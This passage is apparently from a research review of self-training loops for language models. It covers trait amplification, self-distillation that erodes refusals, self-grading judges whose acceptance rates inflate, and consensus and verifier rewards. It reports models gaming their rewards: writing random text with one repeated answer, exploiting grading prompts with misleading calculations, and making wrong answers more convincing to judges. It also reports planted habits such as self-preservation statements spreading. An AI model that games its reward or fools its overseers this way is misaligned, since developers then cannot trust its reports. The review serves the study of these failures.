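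Some harmless training data weakens a model's safety more than other data does. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* ranked Dolly examples by gradient size, meaning how much each one would change the model's weights. Gradients are largest when the example's answer is far from what the model would have written. Qwen2.5 carried out 18% of harmful requests after training on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients, and 6% after training on the middle fifth. By this logic, a model's own output should be among the least damaging training data, because the model already assigns it a high probability.

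### Traits planted at the start

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) mostly bears this out. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits: mystical bliss, a superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or "misalignment", which here meant giving bad advice, such as telling someone to put a whole bonus into one start-up. They then trained the next model on text generated by the first, and so on.

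After each round, GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to twelve questions on a scale from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the trait rating in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above that of the first seeded model.

Two of their three training regimes used plain imitation, one on chat answers and the other on free-form documents. The document regime was a small-scale version of what happens when AI-written web pages enter pre-training. Each round normally started again from the original model, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text. With documents, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs, and only two of those 12 involved the misalignment trait.

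Growth was just as fragile with chat answers. Faith in luck grew in some runs with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it had nearly vanished by the sixth round. Larger samples of text in each round kept bliss steady, in some runs for 20 rounds. Roe and colleagues also used new random seeds to repeat the chat settings that had shown growth. Growth recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model as well. Most of the growth therefore seems to depend on quirks of one particular seeded model, though hopelessness grew again fairly dependably, in 20 of 30 repeats in the standard set-up.

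When a trait did grow, the model's output usually degenerated. Models with the lucky trait ended up writing rows of emojis, and a Llama model with the hopeless trait kept repeating "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural brake, since a developer would notice a model in that state. But their sycophantic models were an exception. Their praise became repetitive, but they remained fluent and congratulated people who planned to stop their medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

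The third regime was preference training. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the newer version better. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, luck and bliss grew reliably across a wide range of settings, and coherence often stayed high. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. When each round restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared.

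Carrying the weights over was not enough on its own. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they did this in document training, which has no rejected answers. In chat training for hopelessness, carrying the weights over made little difference. Reliable growth required both a contrast with an earlier model, which changes the model in the same direction each round, and carrying the weights over, which lets those changes accumulate. Luck also grew reliably when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model.

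They suggest resetting the weights between rounds as a defence. It may be a weaker defence than their results make it look, because their rounds were short. With only two possible answers, one showing the trait and one not, the exact optimum of this kind of preference training is

new odds = reference odds × (latest odds / original odds)^(1/β)

Suppose the original model shows the trait 20% of the time and the latest model 30%. With β = 0.4, the gentlest setting that Roe and colleagues tried, training that continues from the latest model would reach 62%. Training that restarts from the original would still reach 49%, well above 30%. In their main experiments, each round trained on at most 160 pairs, once each, which stops far short of any optimum. They saw a trait grow in only one reset configuration, which combined much more data per round with a learning rate that never declined, and even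 there the growth stopped after the second round. Resetting therefore worked at the scale they tested, but it might not work with longer rounds.

### Self-distillation from a safe start

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful prompts that both of their main models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, at first refused or answered safely, and they planted nothing in the models beforehand. At each step, they trained the model to answer one prompt as it would have with a cue such as "Excellent" added. The newly trained model was then the teacher for the next prompt.

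The rise from 31% to 97% described earlier was in Qwen3's harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe questions. It took six passes through the 20 prompts, or about 120 updates. Phi-4's harmful compliance rose from 26% to 94% in four passes, and the cue "I like Owls" raised it to 89%. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", didn't cause a similar rise in Phi-4 either.

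An appendix reports a comparison that isolates the effect of repetition. With the teacher frozen as the original model, the same procedure with "Excellent" did not raise harmful compliance. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's first 20 safe answers lowered it slightly. In this set-up, the damage therefore depended on the teacher changing along with the student. This is much stronger evidence about repetition than a before-and-after comparison would be, but it covers only one cue and one version of the method.

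In that version, the teacher sees the cue when it writes the answer. In a second version, the student writes the answer without seeing the cue, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities for the student to match. The second version did less harm with "Excellent", though harmful compliance still reached 47% to 57%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed, irrelevant cue with comments from a simulated user, because such a cue is an odd thing to train on. A smaller Qwen3 model played the user, with instructions to be positive and accept refusals. When the teacher wrote the answers, the user only stated a harmless preference beforehand, such as a liking for clear explanations, and Qwen3's harmful compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. When the student wrote them, the user commented afterwards. At first it praised Qwen3's refusals, but harmful compliance still rose to as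 much as 55%. One reason may be that the user in this version was told to praise whatever it saw, so unsafe answers got the same approval as refusals.

Harmful prompts contributed to the effect, but the loop could also raise harmful compliance without them. Random harmless prompts had no effect in early trials. The researchers then searched a large bank of harmless prompts for those whose training updates would most favour unsafe answers, using answers from a model they had already misaligned as a guide. Training on the selected prompts raised Qwen3's harmful compliance to 83% and Phi-4's to 70%. A developer would be unlikely to assemble such a set by accident, so the result shows that harmless-looking data can be enough to raise harmful compliance, but gives little indication of how often this would happen.

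Mixing random harmless prompts in with harmful ones offered little protection. With only five harmful prompts among the 20, harmful compliance reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4 when the teacher wrote the answers. As a possible safeguard, the researchers also trained on the 20 harmless prompts that their search had ranked as least dangerous. Qwen3 became slightly safer, but Phi-4's harmful compliance rose from 26% to 55%. This suggests that developers cannot reliably predict the result by inspecting the prompts.

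Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the increase in compliance grew with model size, reaching 64 percentage points for the largest, while the smallest became slightly safer. The smaller models complied more often to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. Another reason, according to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, is that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so a cue gives them more to learn from.

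### How a small shift might grow

They suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words, and that repetition amplifies the change. Their measurements fit this explanation, because the trained model differed most from the original at the start of its answers, where refusals are easiest to disrupt.

Suppose a cue multiplies the odds of a non-refusing opening by 1.5, and such openings start at 1%. A student that perfectly copies a frozen teacher reaches 1.5% and stays there. If each student instead becomes the next teacher and the cue has the same effect every round, the rate rises to 7% after five rounds, 37% after ten and 82% after fifteen.

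This account doesn't explain why harmful compliance stayed about the same or fell when the researchers added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original models' prompts. The first step therefore can't have simply made the models more compliant. Perhaps the cue first weakened the usual wording of refusals, and the models began to comply only after later rounds. The measurements can't show whether this happened, because KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and do not know which cues have this effect.

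### Why the two studies differ

One study found that repeated training on a model's own output mostly has no effect, while the other found that it can nearly eliminate refusals. Grouping their experiments by what pushed the model to change and what carried over from one round to the next resolves much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Steady push | What carries over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
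| Roe and colleagues: documents | None | Text | Growth in 12 of 270 runs |
| Same, with continued weights | None | Text and weights | No growth |
| Preference pairs, reset weights | Contrast with original model | Text | Mostly no growth |
| Preference pairs, continued weights | Contrast with an earlier model | Text and weights | Reliable growth in luck and bliss |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues: frozen teacher | Cue | Student's weights only | No rise in harmful compliance |
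| Same, with updated teacher | Cue | Weights of student and teacher | 31% to 97% for Qwen3 |

In both studies, the reliable changes came from training that pushed the model in the same direction each round, so each round could build on the last. Training a model simply to imitate its own output doesn't push it in any particular direction. This interpretation goes beyond what either study tested, and the studies differ in other ways that could matter.

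Roe and colleagues asked their models for everyday advice, such as what to do with a lost wallet, and scored its tone and quality. They did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests, which is the behaviour Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied. Refusals are unusually easy to lose, so repeated training could remove them without changing a model's advice. The modest results Roe and colleagues found for their misalignment trait are therefore only weak evidence that refusals would survive.

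The two teams also used different methods to choose which results to report. Roe and colleagues ran large sweeps and counted how often a trait grew. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded checkpoints that produced gibberish more than 5% of the time, then reported the most misaligned one left. Training for longer eventually made the models degenerate, for example by echoing the cue. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point might see much less harm.

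The choice of test also inflates the figure. SORRY-Bench counts any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if the answer is useless. For example, when asked how to kill a polar bear, the altered Qwen3 recommended a broadsword "forged in the fires of the north". StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful an answer is, gave lower results. Qwen3 trained on the selected harmless prompts scored 83% on SORRY-Bench and 24% on StrongREJECT.

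Neither study trained its models to get better at anything. In the self-distillation experiments, skills held steady while refusals collapsed, so a developer who tested only skills would have missed the change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether refusals also collapse when self-distillation makes a model better at, say, programming. Training on reasoning tasks can also weaken refusals, but those training loops check answers, which puts a different pressure on the model.

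### Keeping refusals in place

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Several of its methods treat refusing harmful requests as the old task, and some preserve refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Unforgotten Safety* gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then trained it on school mathematics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model complied with 66% of harmful requests and scored 24.8% in mathematics. With a method called dark experience replay, it complied with 0.5% and scored 22.0%.

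Replay stores a few hundred safety prompts together with the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. Training then minimises

task loss + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

on a mixture of new tasks and stored prompts, where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. This comes close to the precaution that the theory suggested, of computing the penalty on harmful requests too.

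Replay also makes the model too cautious. In a harder test, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the replay model refused 14% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Another method, learning without forgetting, stores no safety prompts but keeps the model's internal states on the new task close to their old values. The model trained this way refused only 3% of those requests, and its harmful compliance stayed below 3%. But when the harmful share of the data doubled to a fifth, its harmful compliance rose to 56%, compared with 3.5% under replay. A self-training loop could have the same problem if its output started to become harmful.

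A penalty on change helps much less when it is applied to the wrong prompts. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* trained models on four tasks in a row and averaged their rate of harmful compliance over the four stages. For Qwen2.5, the average was 36.7% with ordinary training and 33.5% with a KL penalty towards the safety-trained model. One would expect such a small reduction if the penalty covers only the task examples. Leaving out the examples with the largest gradients lowered the average to 10.2%, without stored safety data. This filter may help less when a model trains on its own answers, since few of those should produce large gradients.

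All of these methods were designed for external data and tested only on it. In a self-training loop, replay has one clear advantage over resetting the weights, since a reset also discards any skill the model has gained, except what the new training text can pass on. But the stored responses would have to come from the model as it was before the first round, because a later model's responses might already have drifted.

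## Experiments in which the model grades its own work

When a model trains on its own grades, each round makes highly rated answers more likely, which plain imitation does not do. The model then improves only to the extent that its grades match what its developers wanted. Training can also weaken that match, because it favours any answer that the model overrates.

### Self-rewarding language models

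Most later work builds on a loop from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, at Meta and New York University, started with Llama 2 70B and proceeded as follows:

1. Seed the model. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people, and on 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, and the researchers kept those that ranked answers as people had.
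2. Write new prompts. A separate, fixed chat model wrote these in the style of the seed instructions.
3. Answer each new prompt four times.
4. Grade the answers. The model being trained gives each of its answers up to five points. It does this three times, and the average is the score.
5. Pair the best-scoring answer with the worst, and drop the prompt if they tie.
6. Train on the pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the new model.

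The paper reports three iterations, but the first is the seeded model, so the results cover only two rounds of self-grading. The first round used 3,964 preference pairs and the second used 6,942. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only the highly rated answers to the training data, which did not help. The model improved only when it was trained on pairs, much as planted traits grew reliably only when there was a contrast with an earlier model.

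On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The three models won 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% of these comparisons. The researchers themselves also compared answers to 50 instructions, without knowing which model had written each answer, and likewise preferred the later models. However, a win rate measures a judge's preference, which depends on both the model's skill and other qualities of its answers.

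Scores on tests with an answer key show no such rise. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. The score on a broad knowledge test stayed at 69%. GPT-4's average grade for answers on mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17 out of ten. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak gains to seed prompts that included little reasoning, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

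Answers also grew longer, from an average of 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the higher win rate, since judges tend to prefer longer answers.

The model became slightly better at judging answers, agreeing with people's rankings of paired answers 78.7% of the time at first, then 80.4%, then 81.7%. The researchers describe this as "a kind of virtuous circle", in which a better model grades better and so trains a still better one. But a model trained without the grading examples agreed with people only 65.1% of the time, so the examples, which had been filtered using people's rankings, improved the model's judging far more than the loop did.

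The grading prompt awards points for relevance, coverage of the question, usefulness, clear organisation and expertise. It includes no norm of conduct, such as honesty or avoiding harm. Clear, expert instructions for making a poison could meet all five criteria, although a model with safety training might mark them down anyway. Yuan and colleagues list safety evaluation as future work. They suggest that a judge that improves each round might catch safety problems that earlier versions missed, but this would affect training only if the judge's scores took safety into account.

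### Training the judge, and what happens in later rounds

A judge that does not improve limits what the loop can achieve, so Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained the judge too in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer eleven times. For the answer whose grades varied most, it then compared its gradings in pairs and chose the more accurate of each pair. Preference training on these choices was meant to make the model a better judge.

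After four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage of long answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the judge training, the win rate reached 35.5%. The researchers kept answers at around 2,000 characters by choosing the shortest of the highly rated answers. The model's mathematics again improved only slightly.

The judge also came to favor higher scores. When the model compared two of its own gradings, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. The average score it gave answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds. By the fourth round, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 64.5% of pairs, against 64.4% for the version without judge training, so the training had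 no lasting effect on this measure.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, dispensed with the grading prompt. Their method, DICE, takes the reward from the model's own probabilities:

reward = β × log [ p(answer) under the latest model / p(answer) under the model before it ]

The model scores each answer by how much its last update changed the answer's probability. If the update raised the probability from 2% to 4%, the answer earns β × log 2, where β is a constant. If the update halved the probability, the answer loses the same amount. The reward therefore favours further change in the same direction. That direction came from human preferences at first, but any error in it carries forward. The method also subtracts a penalty for length and mixes in some of the original human preference data.

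Chen and colleagues reported two rounds in their main results and a third in an appendix. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| DICE, Zephyr 7B | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Self-grading with a prompt, Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Self-grading with a prompt, Zephyr 7B | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |

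The drop in the third round erased most of the gain from DICE, and self-grading left Llama 3 below its starting point. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts every round caused the drop, but they did not test this. Wu and colleagues drew 5,000 prompts from a larger pool for each of four rounds and saw gains in every round. This fits the suspicion, though the two methods differ in other ways. The win rates cannot show whether the models became less accurate or only less appealing to GPT-4.

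### An audit with a hidden answer key

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) compared a model's verdicts on its own answers with the correct answers. The main model, Qwen3 4B, answered GSM8K problems in a short format that kept its accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning. It then judged each answer without seeing the correct one, and DPO training made the answers it accepted more likely relative to those it rejected. Zhou tested the model on 1,319 separate problems, using an answer key that was not used in judging or training.

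The model, judging its own answers, accepted 71.6% of them at the start and 93.8% at the end, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The difference between acceptance and accuracy is the judge-truth gap. It depends on three quantities: A, the model's accuracy; T, the share of right answers that the judge accepts; and F, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so

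acceptance = A × T + (1 − A) × F

At the start, A was 0.209, T was 0.964 and F was 0.651. The right answers contribute 0.209 × 0.964 = 0.201 and the wrong ones 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.515. They add up to 0.716, the acceptance rate that Zhou measured. Subtracting A from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − A) × F − A × (1 − T)

The first term measures wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the second measures right answers that it rejected. F cannot exceed 1 and the second term cannot be negative, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that are wrong.

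By this formula, the gap was already 51 points before training. The loop widened it by about 23 points, to 74, close to the ceiling of 79. The headline figure therefore reflects both a poor judge and the effect of training against it.

The judge could have become more lenient as its weights changed, so Zhou also had the original, frozen judge grade the new answers on a subset of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

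A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from preference training itself.

In runs of five rounds, acceptance climbed to about 90% and stayed there, so the problem did not get steadily worse with more rounds. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five.

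### Where the gap stays small

The ceiling is 1 − A, so when the model is usually right, its judge has few chances to make a mistake. Zhou's results follow this pattern.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, short answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B, short answers | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B, with written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
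| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap is negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

When the ceiling is calculated from the current accuracy, it is simple arithmetic and can't be wrong, though Zhou calls it a falsifiable prediction. The informative result is how close training brought the gap to the ceiling when accuracy was low. The gap can also be small even if the judge is poor at rejecting wrong answers. With written reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but few answers were wrong. If developers moved the same model and judge on to harder problems, the room for error would grow again.

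This risk depends on how often the particular model is wrong on the particular task, so difficulty for people is a poor guide to it. For example, Qwen3 4B with its reasoning switched on was right 64% of the time on hard competition problems, and the gap before training was only 9 points.

### Asking other judges

A natural defence is to use a different judge, or several. Zhou gave the 4B model's answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the least inflation.

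| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The loop trained the model only against its own verdicts, but the model's errors also became more convincing to every other judge. Llama was the least affected. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. Even if they had erred independently, the panel would have accepted about 48% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92).

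Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to accept them. The same is true of any panel where an extra approval never makes the panel less likely to accept an answer, including panels that require a majority or a unanimous vote.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

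Selecting a model's outputs by its own verdicts can produce the same inflation without any training. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and submitted the one the model judged best. Compared with submitting a program without selection, this raised the judge-truth gap from 20 points to 59, while the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

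### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge, Qwen3 4B, solved 93% of these problems on its own. But telling it to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure didn't help much, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers.

Requiring the judge to write its own answer before making any comparison worked. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though the other answer was still visible in the prompt. Hiding the other answer worked about as well, and the judge then still accepted 97% of the right answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved in the same way.

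A judge that solves a problem independently and accepts only an exact match approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. When the prompt merely told the judge to recompute, its false acceptance rate was 72%, so the answer it was grading must have influenced its own solution.

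Zhou then used the verdicts of a judge that had not seen the answer as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

The remedy has limits. The model being trained was weak only because the format suppressed its reasoning, so a much more capable solver was available as the judge. A model at the true limit of its ability has no stronger solver to use as a judge. In the coding experiment, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8B judge, but raised it from 59 points to 64 for the 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or tactful refusals.

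### Rewarding agreement

Some self-training loops use no judge and instead reward the model for consistency. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

At first, training on the model's most common answer worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on separate competition problems was about double its original level, matching the result of training on the correct answers. This is a real gain in capability, which neither a win rate nor Zhou's loop can show. The model could learn from the vote because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

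The third training set, DAPO, was harder and contained about 17,400 problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write what looked like random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This is the best possible strategy under this reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. The guarantee for self-rewarding training allows this outcome, in which a model becomes fully confident whether or not it is right. The run had only a very weak KL penalty, and the model's divergence from the original rose sharply as accuracy fell.

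Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. The first is to stop training early, which works if the developers hold back a few problems with known answers; 1% of the training set was enough. The second is to train on the easiest third of the problems, which kept the model improving for three passes through the data. The third is to collect the original model's majority answers once and use them as fixed labels. Training then stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as when the labels were updated. In the self-distillation experiments, too, the harm appeared only when the teacher changed along with the student.

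### Whether stronger judges resist exploitation

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, are more optimistic about judges. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The model learned to exploit three of the four grading prompts they tried, using misleading calculations and formatting, and its real performance suffered. With the fourth, most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as with a mechanical checker.

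In a second experiment, the model wrote its own practice integrals, solved them and had the frozen copy judge the solutions. It reached 43% on problems from a university integration contest, an 8% improvement over the original model. On a simpler set of integrals, the model kept improving even though the judge accepted wrong solutions in roughly 10% of cases and rejected correct ones in roughly 10%, so a model can still learn from an imperfect judge.

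The claim about stronger judges is based on results with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the judge, a version of Qwen with extra reasoning training improved from 50% to 67% on the contest problems, although GPT-4o scored only 42% on them. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to prompt wording and, according to Simonds and colleagues, resisted exploitation. They suggest that judges may improve faster than models learn to fool them, but leave open whether this will hold as both become more capable.

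Zhou's results seem to contradict this, since Qwen3 14B still accepted 77% of the wrong answers, but the tasks differ. One can check a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic, and an integral by differentiating it, without solving the original problem. Checking a bare answer to a word problem usually means solving it again. Simonds and colleagues also showed their judge only the final solution, so the model could not persuade it with an explanation, whereas Zhou's judge also saw the working. And GPT-4o is probably much stronger than any of Zhou's judges, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. So the two papers do not settle whether strength alone keeps a judge from accepting wrong answers on tasks that are hard to check.

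A grading prompt that works on a small sample may do poorly elsewhere. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), one prompt agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the sample used to tune it, but only 52% on the full set.

### How the candidate answers tilt the preferences

Even a judge with no bad preferences can reinforce a bad behavior, because it can only choose among the answers the model supplies. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

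In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in only 0.12%. After preference training or reinforcement learning on this data, the share of test answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. Human raters produced a similar imbalance in the pairs.

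The covariance formula explains this with the habit in place of safety, because it applies regardless of why the habit goes with better answers. Suppose half of a model's answers promote a brand, and those answers receive 1.5 times the weight of the others because they are better. As long as that difference in quality lasts, the share that promotes the brand rises to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five.

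Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and expressions of a wish for self-preservation. All nine became more common when a reward model picked the best of several answers. In the "AI" experiment, four reward models from other sources also strengthened the habit, although none of them favoured the word. The habit did not spread when answers with and without the word were about equally good.

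Retraining the reward model on fresh answers eventually slowed the habit's spread, but it also slowed the gains in quality. Reward models designed to resist such errors either failed to prevent the spread or lost much of the improvement.

The model did not need a plan to tamper. The researchers built the link between quality and habit into it, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. If they do, a self-grading loop is vulnerable in two ways, because the same model writes the answers and grades them. Making the judge fairer would fix the grades but leave the problem in the answers.

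### Correctness, honesty and the norms left out

None of these experiments shows ordinary self-grading making a model more capable while also making it follow its developers' norms less closely. Accuracy did not rise in Zhou's loop. It rose when Shafayat and colleagues rewarded agreement and when Simonds and colleagues used a judge, but their tests covered mathematics, not conduct. Hahm and colleagues saw quality and unwanted habits rise together, but only after they deliberately linked the two.

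Zhou's result comes closest to a finding about honesty. A person who relied on the trained model's answers would be no better informed than before and more likely to believe the errors. If the developers' norm is that a model should not mislead people, the model's behaviour got worse. But dishonesty usually requires the speaker to know that a statement is false, and Zhou did not test that. The model could solve most of the problems when it was free to reason, but the short format prevented it from reasoning, so it may not have known which of its answers were wrong. The loop rewarded persuasive errors, which gives reason to expect dishonesty from a model that does know, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

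Other norms are almost entirely untested. Nobody reported how often the models in these self-grading loops refused harmful requests before and after training, although ordinary fine-tuning can destroy refusals within a few dozen updates. Nor did anyone check whether the models still protected private information or admitted uncertainty. Self-play can improve safety when the judge scores safety. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports safety gains that held up under independent judges. But its reward came from separate guard models, so it doesn't show whether a model's own grades would have the same effect.

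Zhou's audit could in principle extend to conduct, with A as the share of answers that follow a norm. If a model handles 98% of sensitive requests as its developers intend, its judge can overstate that share by at most 2 points. But if the judge accepts breaches, training can make them more common, and the maximum overstatement grows as A falls. The audit would therefore have to run after every round. It would also need an answer key for conduct, which people would have to write from the developers' norms and keep out of training.

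## Experiments in which answers are checked: reasoning bootstraps and self-play

When a mechanical check scores the answers, a self-training loop does not have to rely on the model's assessment of its own work, and a wrong answer gets no reward, however convincing it looks. Such loops are also a good test of what happens to a model's conduct when training rewards only skill.

### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

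Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early loop of this kind around GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. One round goes as follows:

1. Show the model about ten questions with worked reasoning, then have it reason through and answer every question in the training set.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write reasoning that leads to it. Keep this reasoning too if it ends in the right place, but delete the hint from the training example.
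4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and use the result in the next round.

Without the hints, the model trains only on problems it can already solve, so progress ends when it stops solving new ones. Each round also restarts from the original weights. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, this kind of reset mostly stopped traits from growing.

The loop raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, from 36.6% to 72.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone reached 60.0%. On GSM8K, the loop raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%.

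The filter checks only the model's final answer, not how the model reached it. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a guess is right a fifth of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions, always getting those right, and guesses on the rest. It answers 52% of the questions correctly, and 23% of the reasoning that passes the filter is unsound. With two options per question, the unsound share would be 43%. Zelikman and colleagues recognise this problem but do not solve it.

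Their examples show flawed reasoning that passes the answer check. One question asked where a small dog was likely to be barking after a squirrel ran home. The model's explanation included the statement "Squirrels are not small dogs", but its answer, the tree, was correct. When the training examples included hints, the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. In one case, its explanation said that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France could be at an airport, but it then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

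Unsound reasoning at least reduces accuracy, because it tends to fail on new problems. When the researchers made sampling more random, the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on these made it worse. In arithmetic, its written working became meaningless. An insult in the reasoning, or a false claim about the person asking, would pass the same filter without making later answers less accurate, so nothing in the training loop would correct it.

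The experiment can't show whether that happens, because Zelikman and colleagues did not test conduct. They measured accuracy and had 20 people rank explanations, and those people found the explanations somewhat better after training.

### From filtering to reinforcement

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the mechanical check but also learns from failures. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so in GRPO, before rescaling, each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Training makes the two successful attempts more likely and the other six less likely.

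Zelikman and colleagues show that their filter approximates a simpler version of this method, in which the direction of the update is

average of [ 1 if the answer is right, 0 if not ] × gradient of log p(reasoning and answer)

The gradient is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of that attempt. The zero removes every failed attempt, as the filter does. A successful attempt counts as a whole, so the update reinforces everything in it, not only the steps that led to the answer.

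### A model that sets its own problems

The loop in STaR still needs problems that people have written. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed these as well by having one model both set and solve coding tasks. Each task is built from a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model usually invents the program and the input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then solves three kinds of problem:

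- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
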